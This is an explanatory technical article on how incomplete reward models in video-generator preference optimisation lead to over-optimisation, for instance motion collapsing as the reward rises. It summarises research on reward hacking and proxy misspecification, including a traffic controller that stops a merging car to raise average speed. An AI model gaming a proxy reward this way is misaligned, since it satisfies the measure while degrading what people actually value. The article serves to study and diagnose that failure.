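# When the reward model misses motion or long-range consistency: effects on preference optimisation, tests and remedies

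## How generative models are trained against a learned reward

Generative models produce text, images or video by sampling from a probability distribution learned from many examples. In this first stage of training, called pretraining, a video model learns to produce clips like those on the web, which are not always the clips people want. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Video Generation Models* that pretrained models tend to produce static scenes or very small movements, because limited motion lowers the risk of visible errors. Developers therefore add a second stage, preference optimisation, in which they fine-tune the generator towards outputs that people prefer.

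People cannot judge every sample used in training, so a second network, the reward model, usually does it for them. It takes an output and its prompt and returns a score that predicts how much people would like the output. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one example, VideoReward, which was trained on human comparisons of generated clips. The results of training therefore depend heavily on reward fidelity, which is how closely the reward model's ranking matches careful human judgement, including on the outputs that training itself produces. Fidelity can be poor on realistic motion and on consistency over a long output even when the score looks fine.

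### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A reward model can learn from preference pairs, each made up of two outputs for the same prompt and an annotator's choice between them. Annotators could also rate each output on a fixed scale, but comparisons capture finer differences. Liu and colleagues had the same annotators do both, then trained reward models on each kind of label. The model trained on pairs was more accurate at every dataset size. Their explanation is that people can still tell two videos apart after giving both the same rating.

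To get from choices to scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a person prefers output A to output B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. Suppose clip A scores 2.5 and clip B scores 1.5. The difference is 1, and the formula predicts that people choose A about 73% of the time. A difference of 3 gives 95%, and a difference of zero gives an even split. Adding 10 to both scores changes nothing, so a single score means little by itself. Training adjusts the network until the recorded choices become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the negative logarithm of this probability over all pairs.

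The model makes the strong assumption that one number per output accounts for everybody's choices. That number has to combine sharpness, motion and fit to the prompt, trading them off at whatever rate the labels imply.

### The objective and its solution

Raising the score without limit would be a bad idea, since the reward model is only an approximation. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the generator as it stood before preference optimisation:

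$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the output, $\pi$ the generator in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability $\pi$ gives an output to the probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives it, averaged over outputs from $\pi$. It is zero when the two models agree. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly divergence is penalised. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the generator near the outputs on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety where the generator might otherwise settle on a few high-scoring answers.

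This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In words, the ideal result is the reference distribution with each output reweighted by the exponential of its reward. The form is much older than generative AI; *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) identifies it with the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and traces it through control theory of the 2000s.

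The exponential turns small differences in score into large differences in probability. If the reference model produces two clips equally often and one scores a single point higher, the higher-scoring clip becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other with $\beta = 1$, about 55 times as likely with $\beta = 0.25$, and about 22,000 times as likely with $\beta = 0.1$. Two clips with equal rewards keep their relative odds, and an output to which the reference model gives zero probability stays at zero. Real training only approximates this solution, so a given run may end with different probabilities.

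### From noise to video

Most current video generators are diffusion or flow models. To train a flow model, developers take a real clip $x_0$, draw random noise $x_1$ of the same size, and mix the two as $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$, with $t$ between 0 and 1. The network receives the mixture and the prompt and learns to predict the direction $x_1 - x_0$, which leads from the clip towards the noise. Generation starts from noise at $t = 1$ and takes small denoising steps against the predicted direction until it reaches a clean clip at $t = 0$. Older types of diffusion model predict the noise itself, but the procedure is otherwise similar.

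All of this happens on a compressed version of the video, called the latent. An encoder turns the video into this much smaller array of numbers, and a decoder turns the finished latent back into frames. Li and colleagues point out that modern encoders compress time as well as space, which makes large models practical but also makes fine temporal detail harder to affect during later training. Some reward models skip the decoder for speed and score the latent directly, often while it is still noisy. *CoRe* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models of this kind.

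The clips involved are short. Liu and colleagues built their preference dataset from twelve generators dating from June 2023 to September 2024, all of which produced clips of three to six seconds. Five of the six newest produced exactly five seconds. Memory and computation are a large part of the reason, though probably not the only one. *Video Diffusion Alignment via Reward Gradients* (Prabhudesai, Mendonca and colleagues, 2024) reports that training memory grows in proportion to the number of generated frames. Where a transformer compares every part of a clip with every other part, computation grows even faster. Prabhudesai and colleagues also tried chaining short clips together by using a model's last frame as the start of the next clip, but the results were poor because the model had never trained on its own output. Longer generators now exist, and Li and colleagues mention minute-long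 sequences, but a reward model trained only on five-second clips has had no labels on what happens after the first five seconds.

### Five ways of using a reward

Best-of-N selection does not change the generator's weights. A user samples N outputs for one prompt, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. This extra computation is repeated at every use, and returns diminish as N grows. The chance that at least one of N samples lies in the generator's top one per cent by reward is $1 - 0.99^N$, about 15% for N = 16 and 63% for N = 100. Selection cannot create a new kind of output because every candidate comes from the unmodified generator, but with a large N it will find existing outputs that the reward model overrates.

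Reward backpropagation uses the gradient of the reward model, which is a differentiable network. This gradient gives the direction in which each pixel of each frame should change to raise the score, and the chain rule carries it back through the decoder and the denoising steps to the generator's weights. Prabhudesai and colleagues applied this to video in VADER. They argue that it beats methods that receive one number per video, and that the advantage grows with the size of the output. In their comparison, the gap in reward after 100 training steps did widen as resolution rose. Backpropagating through the full chain takes a lot of memory, so practitioners shorten it. VADER's experiments send the gradient through a single denoising step. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) uses the last few steps, with a vision-language model (one that takes video and text and answers in text) as the reward. In its simplest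 version, the score is the log-probability of the model's answer when asked whether the video matches the prompt. *DOLLAR* (2024) proposes a latent reward model, so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the decoder and a large scoring network. VADER's objective is expected reward with no KL term. Prabhudesai and colleagues rely on the shortened chain to limit over-optimisation (also called reward hacking), where the reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

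Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) needs only the scores. The generator produces a group of outputs for each prompt, and the algorithm computes each output's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four clips scoring 2, 3, 3 and 4 get advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training then makes the steps that led to the last clip more probable and those that led to the first less probable, usually with a KL penalty. The score can come from a frozen reward model, as *Reinforcement Learning in Vision* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes, or from an automatic check, as in Li and colleagues' work. Flow models were harder to train this way because their usual sampler is deterministic and leaves too little variety within a group. According to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), Flow-GRPO was the first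 method to overcome this problem in visual generation, by adding randomness to each step. *DanceGRPO* (2025) applied the algorithm to text-to-video and image-to-video models.

Reward-weighted training is closest to ordinary supervised learning. The generator trains on a set of clips with its usual loss, but each clip's loss is multiplied by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward. This is almost the same as the exact solution above. In Flow-RWR, the version by Liu and colleagues, the weight is $e^{r}$, so a clip that scores two points higher counts 7.4 times as much. The generator still learns only from clips in the set, so a desirable kind of motion that appears in none of them gets no weight.

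Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, drops the separate reward model, and the preference labels play the reward's part. Rafailov and colleagues started from the exact solution and turned it round, writing the reward in terms of the generator that would be optimal for it:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward constant $Z(x)$ is the same for both outputs in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry model depends only on differences, so the constant cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can compute from the generator, the reference model and the labels:

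$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

with $y_w$ the preferred output, $y_l$ the rejected one and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. If people's choices follow Bradley-Terry, this loss and the KL-penalised objective have the same optimum, a derivation that *FestDPO* (2026) repeats for fast image and video generators. A flow model offers no practical way to compute the probability of a finished clip, so Liu and colleagues substitute prediction errors: their Flow-DPO rewards the network for improving on the reference model's predictions more for the preferred clip than for the rejected one. It outperformed both Flow-RWR and plain supervised fine-tuning in their tests. DPO leaves nobody a reward model to audit, but anything the annotators overlooked still passes into the generator.

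### What the VBench measures record

Developers need a measure other than the reward itself, and for video they commonly use *VBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023), a suite of automatic measures. It splits video quality into sixteen dimensions, with roughly a hundred prompts for each. Four of these dimensions matter most for motion. The right-hand column shows how a clip in which nothing moves would score on each, based on the definitions.

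| Measure | How VBench computes it | A completely frozen clip |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging quality | A trained predictor rates each frame for blur, noise and over-exposure; the score is the average over frames | Scores as well as its one frame |
| Subject consistency | Similarity of image features between each frame and both the first frame and the preceding one, averaged | Perfect score |
| Motion smoothness | Remove every other frame, reconstruct the missing ones with an interpolation model, and measure the error; less error gives a higher score | At or near the top |
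| Dynamic degree | Estimate movement between frames, average the largest 5% of movements in the clip, and classify the clip as static or not; the score is the share of non-static clips | Counts as static |

Huang and colleagues added dynamic degree because some generators produced static videos even for prompts that described movement, which gave them an unfair advantage on the other temporal measures. Dynamic degree is a crude correction because it counts clips that move without grading the movement, so a camera pan or a physically absurd lurch can qualify. Motion smoothness favours slow movement, which is the easiest to reconstruct by interpolation because interpolation assumes simple motion over a few frames. Papers usually multiply all these scores by 100.

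### Two ways for a reward to fail

Some rewards are insensitive to a quality even in ordinary outputs, and frame-by-frame scoring is the clearest example. For several of their experiments, Prabhudesai and colleagues took a reward model built for still images and averaged its score over the frames of a video. Shuffling the frames does not change that average, so no amount of extra image labels would make the reward sensitive to motion. They recognised that such a reward could lead to identical or incoherent frames, but reported that this did not happen and suggested that pretraining had prevented it. That explanation is plausible, but their runs took only about twelve hours on two GPUs, which is little evidence of what would happen in longer training.

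A reward model can also be accurate on its training data but wrong about the new outputs that optimisation produces. Su and colleagues argue that this is the main problem with latent reward models, because the generator moves into a region where no outputs have been labelled. They trained a generator for 1,000 steps against a latent reward model whose scoring layers stayed fixed. The average score of real clips barely changed, from 0.551 to 0.540, while that of generated clips rose from 0.666 to 0.781 as imaging quality fell. The reward model already scored generated clips above real ones before the first step, so some of the error was there from the start and optimisation enlarged it.

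More data of the original kind would not necessarily prevent this. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when no set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce people's preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on which outputs the annotators compared. For example, if most people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, no three scores can express all three preferences, and the best fit depends on how often each pair appears. A reward model can therefore be the best possible fit for the reference model's clips and still be wrong for the clips that the generator makes a few hundred updates later.

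## Why optimisation reduces qualities that the reward leaves out

Preference optimisation can change motion even when the reward neither credits nor penalises it. This happens when, in the generator's outputs, motion is correlated with the qualities that the reward does measure. For example, if the sharpest clips tend to move least, training the generator for sharpness will also reduce movement.

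### A worked example with two qualities

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose each clip has a scored quality $a$, such as sharpness, and an unscored quality $m$, such as realistic motion. Across the reference model's outputs, $a$ and $m$ follow a joint Gaussian distribution (a two-dimensional bell curve) with correlation $\rho$. The reward equals $a$.

The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective multiplies each clip's probability by $e^{a/\beta}$. For a Gaussian, this slides the bell curve of $a$ upwards by $\sigma_a^2/\beta$, where $\sigma_a$ is its standard deviation, and leaves its width unchanged. The KL divergence of that slide is $\sigma_a^2/2\beta^2$, so $a$ rises by $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ standard deviations. Clips of equal sharpness keep their relative odds, which preserves the relation between $a$ and $m$. The average of $m$ therefore moves by $\rho$ of its own standard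 deviations for every standard deviation that $a$ moves:

$$\Delta m = \rho\,\sigma_m\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

If $\rho = -0.4$, the standard deviation of $m$ is 10 points and the KL divergence is 2, then the square root is 2 and the average of $m$ falls by 8 points, although the reward does not include it. If the average was initially 50 and a clip counts as static below 40, the share of static clips grows from 16% to 42%. With $\rho = +0.4$ the average would rise by 8 points, and with $\rho = 0$ it would not change.

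Because of the square root, the loss also comes early. Half of the 8 points are lost by a KL divergence of 0.5, so cutting the divergence to a quarter only halves the loss.

$\rho$ is a property of the generator's outputs, so we cannot determine it by inspecting the reward model. For sharpness and motion, there is some reason to expect $\rho$ to be negative, because pretrained generators make fewer visible errors when little moves. A negative value would be consistent with the motion loss that researchers have measured in trained video generators, though it may not be the whole cause.

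In this model, quality never rises and then falls, so the model can't explain over-optimisation by itself. Suppose people judge a clip by $a + wm$, where $w$ is the weight they give to motion, and both qualities have a standard deviation of 10. Each additional unit of $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ changes the average judgement by $10 - 4w$ points, so the average rises throughout if $w$ is below 2.5 and falls throughout if $w$ is above 2.5. For quality to rise first and fall later, each point gained in $a$ has to bring a larger loss of motion as optimisation continues.

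### When qualities compete for the same resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this kind of trade-off. The world in the model has $L$ attributes, and people's utility rises with each of them. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, so once resources run out, one attribute can rise only if another falls. A machine receives a proxy (a stand-in objective) that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the others. The machine improves the proxy step by step until the proxy approaches its highest feasible value.

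Their first theorem is that if this process converges to some state, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its minimum in that state. If such an attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the process would not have converged.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommender that has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the recommender starts with 1 point each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, so total utility is 16. Shifting resources towards revenue and engagement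 at first raises total utility, which peaks at 20 when each attribute has 5 points. Beyond this turning point, which the Gaussian example lacked, the proxy can still rise but total utility falls. The proxy peaks at about 7.1 points each for revenue and engagement, with nothing left for the other two attributes. Total utility is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that an unmentioned attribute at its minimum is not always a disaster, but their second theorem gives conditions under which it is. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall low enough. Complete optimisation of an incomplete proxy then pushes utility below any given level. This typically happens because of diminishing returns. Each further point of revenue is worth less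 to people, or uses up more resources, while the attributes sacrificed for it become more valuable.

The theory only partly fits a video generator held near its reference model. Competition for resources is plausible, because a network of fixed size with a fixed number of denoising steps may have to trade fine detail against movement. But a pretrained generator probably hasn't reached its limits, so training could improve both for a while. The second theorem's unlimited loss doesn't carry over, because a clip can't have less motion than a frozen one. Freezing would ruin a clip of a galloping horse but hardly matter for one of a mountain at dawn. More motion also isn't always better, so the attribute would have to be something like "motion appropriate to the prompt".

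Of the assumptions in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, complete optimisation fits preference optimisation least well. With a KL penalty, the exact solution stays a finite distance from the reference model, and an unscored quality unrelated to the reward does not change. In their model, optimisation reduces even an unrelated attribute to free resources for the rewarded ones. Training without a KL term, as in VADER, comes closer to their setting if it runs for long enough.

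They also consider a machine that must hold constant every attribute the proxy leaves out. Under that restriction, if the proxy matches people's utility for the attributes it covers, every gain in the proxy is a real gain. A KL penalty instead discourages any change in the output distribution, whether or not the change is welcome. In the Gaussian example, also holding the average of $m$ fixed would multiply the largest possible gain in $a$ at a given divergence by $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, reducing it from 2 standard deviations to 1.83. This would give up 8% of the improvement in sharpness and prevent the entire 8-point loss of motion. Holding $m$ fixed requires measuring it, and choosing a better value of $\beta$ does not remove that requirement.

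### Proxies that leave nothing out

Optimising a reward can reduce what people value even if the reward responds to every attribute they care about. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, report Neth's (2026) objection that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that omit attributes. A proxy could respond to every attribute and still simplify what people value. Cross and colleagues find conditions under which such a proxy can also be catastrophic, meaning that unlimited optimisation drives human value to its minimum.

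In one of their examples, a machine controls two railway switches. People value the three safe settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains collide, at 0. The machine's values are the same for the safe settings, but it values the collision at 1.0. The example shows that a proxy can match people's values in three of four states and still be highest in the worst one, but it does not show how likely training is to produce such a proxy.

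It also concerns the limit of unlimited optimisation, and before that limit the starting distribution makes a large difference. Cross and colleagues' "Boltzmann optimiser" has the same form as the KL-penalised solution, so we can calculate the outcome at $\beta = 0.1$. If the four settings start out equally likely, the collision's final probability is 70%. If the collision starts at 0.1% and the safe settings share the rest equally, it ends at 0.7%, and average human value rises from 0.67 to 0.87. The same misjudgement does little harm when the reference model almost never produces the overrated output. However, nearly static clips are not rare among the outputs of pretrained video generators.

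### Wrong weights, wrong concepts and wrong scope

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sorted faulty rewards by the kind of mistake and tested nine. They trained controllers on a proxy reward in four simulated environments (road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game) and evaluated them on the true reward. The video examples in this table are hypothetical and not theirs.

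| Mistake | Meaning | Traffic example | Video example | Proxies that lowered the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | The right qualities with the wrong relative importance | Too small a penalty for acceleration, which raises emissions | Motion counts for a tenth of what viewers would give it | 1 of 4 |
| Wrong ontology | A different quantity stands in for the intended concept | Average speed in place of commuting time | Pixel displacement in place of realistic motion, so that a camera pan scores well | 3 of 4 |
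| Wrong scope | The right quantity, measured over too small a domain | Speed on highways only, which pushes congestion onto local streets | Consistency over the first five seconds of a one-minute clip | 1 of 1 |

Nine cases are too few to rank the mistakes by danger, and the categories overlap. Pan and colleagues classify a pandemic proxy that omits political cost as wrong ontology, though one could equally call the omission a weight of zero. The counts also come only from varying the size of the controller's network. When they varied the length of training, optimising an Atari proxy with too small a penalty for jerky movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although the table counts that proxy as harmless.

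In their best-known case, the reward was average speed. Small networks learned to let a car merge onto a highway by slowing the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the merging car, which kept the many cars on the highway moving fast but left the stopped car's passengers stuck. The change was abrupt, and in four of the nine cases the true reward dropped sharply at some network size, with little warning in the smaller networks' results.

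Pan and colleagues also measured the correlation between proxy and true reward. The proxy with a negative correlation did the most damage, as the Gaussian example would predict, and pairs with a very high correlation showed no reward hacking. But hacking also occurred with some clearly positive correlations, which would have guaranteed improvement in the Gaussian example. This may be partly because the correlation was lower for trained controllers than for the same controllers early in training. A developer who checks a reward model only on the reference model's outputs would measure the higher correlation, from before optimisation.

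### The rise and fall of true quality

The first systematic measurements of over-optimisation with learned reward models came from work on text. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed far more quality judgements than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They treated its score, the gold reward, as the true measure of quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against each proxy and measured how the gold reward changed.

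They wrote the results in terms of $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, measured from the starting model. Best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning followed different curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-N curve is a parabola that peaks at $d = \alpha/2\gamma$, where the gold reward is $\alpha^2/4\gamma$. With the illustrative values $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.25$, the gold reward peaks at 1 when $d = 2$ (a KL divergence of 4), and the gain disappears at a divergence of 16. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\gamma - 1}$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the gold reward peaks at 1.36 when $d \approx 2.7$ (a divergence of about 7.4), and the gain disappears at a divergence of about 55.

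For best-of-N, the KL divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, where $N$ is the number of samples. A divergence of 4 corresponds to picking the best of roughly 150 samples, and the divergence of 2 in the two-quality example to picking the best of about 19. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence for the same effect. KL divergence is therefore poor for comparing methods, though it works well for tracking a single method.

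Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the best-of-N curve using data with up to 1,000 samples, and it still held when they tested it on up to 60,000. The curve describes averages and can be far off for a single prompt. For the prompt "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers by proxy score was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a muddled answer about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, and the gold score recovered to 0.55.

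Larger proxies had smaller values of $\gamma$, so quality peaked later and higher. More preference data also helped above about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change the gold reward, but using four times as many distinct comparisons changed it substantially. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same divergence, though Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes.

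Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in quality mainly to outputs outside the proxy's training data, where patterns that held in that data no longer do. In their example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns that longer is always better, and optimisation then lengthens answers past the point where this improves them. Random error in the proxy can't be the whole explanation. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise of the same variance, the gold reward still rises by half a point, on average, for every point gained on the proxy.

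They also note the resemblance to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which the proxy omits relevant features. For video, both explanations could easily apply. The first gains in sharpness might come from removing noise and flicker, which doesn't reduce motion. Once those gains run out, the remaining way to sharpen frames may be to reduce motion. In the two-quality example, $\rho$ would start near zero and become negative during training. This is a conjecture about video that the text experiments don't test.

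The result on the KL penalty is the hardest to reconcile with standard practice. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, the gold reward depended only on the model's KL divergence from its starting point, not on the strength of the penalty. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would have done. At equal divergence, it raised the proxy score without measurably raising the gold reward, which widened the gap between them. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings, and two policies at the same KL divergence can differ in quality. Still, the result agrees with the Gaussian example, where the divergence alone determines how much $m$ falls.

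These results all assume that the gold model's labels are correct. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation is that human labels can also differ from what people actually want. If annotators overlook a quality, curves of this kind would not show its loss.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO can over-optimise even though it never queries a reward model about new outputs. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same hump-shaped curve. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using about 92,000 preference pairs, and had GPT-4 judge how often the results beat the summaries in the dataset. They tested seven penalty strengths each for DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same comparison.

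As the penalty weakened and the divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. Runs with a weak penalty usually did best after only a quarter of the data, then got worse. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted the win rates with half the error of a parabola in KL. A parabola in $d$ fitted about as well as their curve, so the evidence for a rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for any one formula. IPO was less prone to this decline, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline.

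Rafailov and colleagues suggest that this happens because the preference pairs leave too much undetermined. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers, with one vote for A over B and one for B over A in the data. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B, so it is lowest whenever the two are equally likely. Probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% achieve this, but so do probabilities of almost 0% for A and B and almost 100% for C, which was never compared with anything. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of the possible outputs, so many outputs are in C's position. In a small artificial task with a single preference pair, all three methods moved probability onto sequences absent from the data.

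Rafailov and colleagues also found that, under DPO and SLiC, a model's accuracy at predicting held-out preferences had little or no relation to the quality of its summaries, so developers can't rely on that accuracy to detect over-optimisation. Small models and models with a tight KL budget also relied more on answer length. The researchers suggest that limited capacity makes a model extrapolate along simple features. Stillness is a simple feature of video, so a video model could conceivably take a similar shortcut, but their experiments involved only text.

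### How far to optimise with a given amount of data

Gao and colleagues saw that more preference data delayed the downturn but found no clean law for it. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. Their model contains many possible responses whose true rewards come independently from a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. A developer has $M$ pairwise comparisons and may move the generator by a KL divergence of at most $K$. The average gain in true reward then has an upper limit of roughly

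$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are suitable answers to a given prompt. It indicates how well comparisons made for one prompt carry over to another.

The limit has two parts because either divergence or data can be scarce. When divergence is scarce, the limit is $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, which equals the gain in the scored quality in the two-quality example. When data are scarce, $M$ comparisons can include at most $2M$ responses, and they give no information about any others. The generator can do no better than choose the best suitable response among those $2M$, and the expected maximum of $n$ Gaussian draws grows only like $\sqrt{2\log n}$. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy that come within a constant factor of the limit, with either noisy or perfect labels.

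This means that the divergence budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a rule that the older curves lacked. A smaller budget gives up some of the gain the data could support, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. The growth is very slow: with $p = 1$, the most favourable value, 600 comparisons justify a divergence of about 6.4 and 300,000 justify about 12.6. Five hundred times as much data raises the attainable gain by about 40%. Since $p$ is unknown in practice and the matching bounds differ by a constant, the rule is better suited to adjusting a budget when a dataset grows than to choosing one from scratch.

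Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model that supplied the gold labels. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy could reach. This maximum grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 97% to 99% of the variation with noiseless labels and about 95% or 96% with noisy ones. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted far worse. The evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ is weaker, because both fitted the smallest proxies' results equally well. Aouad and colleagues optimised only by best-of-N selection and by reweighting a fixed pool of samples. They trained no generator and used no human labels, so it is unclear whether the rule holds in an actual training run.

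In this law, the true reward is whatever preferences the labels reflect. If annotators' choices carry no information about motion, collecting more labels will justify a larger divergence budget without protecting motion. In the two-quality example, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and raising the budget to match would increase the loss of $m$ from 14 points to 20.

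## What happens to a video generator trained on an incomplete reward

In September 2026, Su and colleagues published measurements of a training run in which motion fell as the reward rose. This was the same 1,000-step run in which a fixed latent reward model scored generated clips further and further above real ones. They trained Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, an open text-to-video generator with 1.3 billion parameters, by backpropagating the reward through a single denoising step. Throughout the run, they also trained the generator on real clips with the ordinary flow-matching loss. This second loss, which they call an anchor, is meant to keep the generator's outputs close to real video.

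| Training step | Reward | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency | Spread of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 | 1.16 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 97.04 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 | 0.74 |

Dynamic degree was measured on 72 clips, and the number with substantial motion fell from 49 to 39 and then to 20. In both halves of the run, dynamic degree fell by just under 4 points for each 0.01 gain in reward. The two-quality Gaussian example predicts a constant rate like this, though three checkpoints are a weak test. The loss of imaging quality per 0.01 gain in reward nearly doubled between the two halves, from 0.23 to 0.41 points.

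Imaging quality fell along with motion, which is evidence against the idea that the generator traded motion for sharpness. The score must have risen for another reason. The last column of the table fits Su and colleagues' explanation that the generator had moved beyond the reward model's training data. That column compares the typical distance between neighbouring generated clips, measured in the reward model's internal features, with the same distance for real clips. The generated clips were more spread out than real ones at first and much less so by step 500. Nearly all of this narrowing came before most of the motion loss.

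In a second fixed-reward run in the same paper, dynamic degree at step 500 was about where it had started, but imaging quality had dropped to 60.01. By the same step, the run in the table had lost 14 points of dynamic degree and less than one point of imaging quality. Su and colleagues also plot the reward during anchored training and describe no clear upward trend over 2,500 updates, which is hard to reconcile with the rise in the table. These are single runs, and a different quality fell first in each. The motion loss in the first run is large enough to take seriously, but it doesn't show that every fixed reward will make a generator's videos nearly static within 1,000 steps.

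The choice of reward model also affected how soon the generator's videos lost motion. Su and colleagues built four reward models, each on features from a different depth of the generator's network, and counted generator updates until dynamic degree fell below 30. The counts ranged from 290 to 850. Accuracy on held-out preference pairs did not predict their order, since motion lasted 290 updates with a reward model that was 71.6% accurate and 420 with one that was 68.2% accurate. The correlation between reward and imaging quality on generated clips did predict the order, rising from 0.37 for the reward model with the lowest count to 0.54 for the one with the highest. With only four reward models this could be chance, but Rafailov and colleagues also found held-out accuracy to be a poor guide in their text experiments.

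### Why stiller clips score as more consistent

Subject consistency rose by 1.24 points in the first run, although the videos were getting worse. This measure depends on the similarity between frames, so the score drops when a horse turns its head or walks behind a tree, even if the horse looks as it should.

The increase in static clips is enough to explain the rise in subject consistency. In related runs, Su and colleagues found that static clips averaged 98 on this measure and moving clips about 95. If those averages also held here, changing 29 of the 72 clips from moving to static would add 1.2 points. The averages are rounded, so the close match with the observed rise is partly luck, but the subjects in the remaining moving clips needn't have become any more consistent.

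VBench's combined quality score does little to correct for this. In the weights listed in *Reward Forcing* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), dynamic degree counts half as much as each of the six other measures. Four of those six favour stillness. Self Forcing, a fast generator in the paper's comparison, has a quality score of 84.59. If every clip it produced froze but the individual frames looked the same as before, dynamic degree would fall to zero, the four measures that favour stillness would rise to their maximum, and the quality score would be about 82.4. Three working video generators in the same comparison score lower.

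### Faster collapse without real clips

Without the anchor, the generator broke down much sooner. The reward climbed to about 0.95 within roughly 20 updates. The videos began to blur around step 15, showed grid-like artefacts by step 24 and had collapsed by step 100. Anyone watching the samples would have noticed this, but the anchored run's failure was harder to see because a single frame from step 1,000 would look only slightly worse than one from the start.

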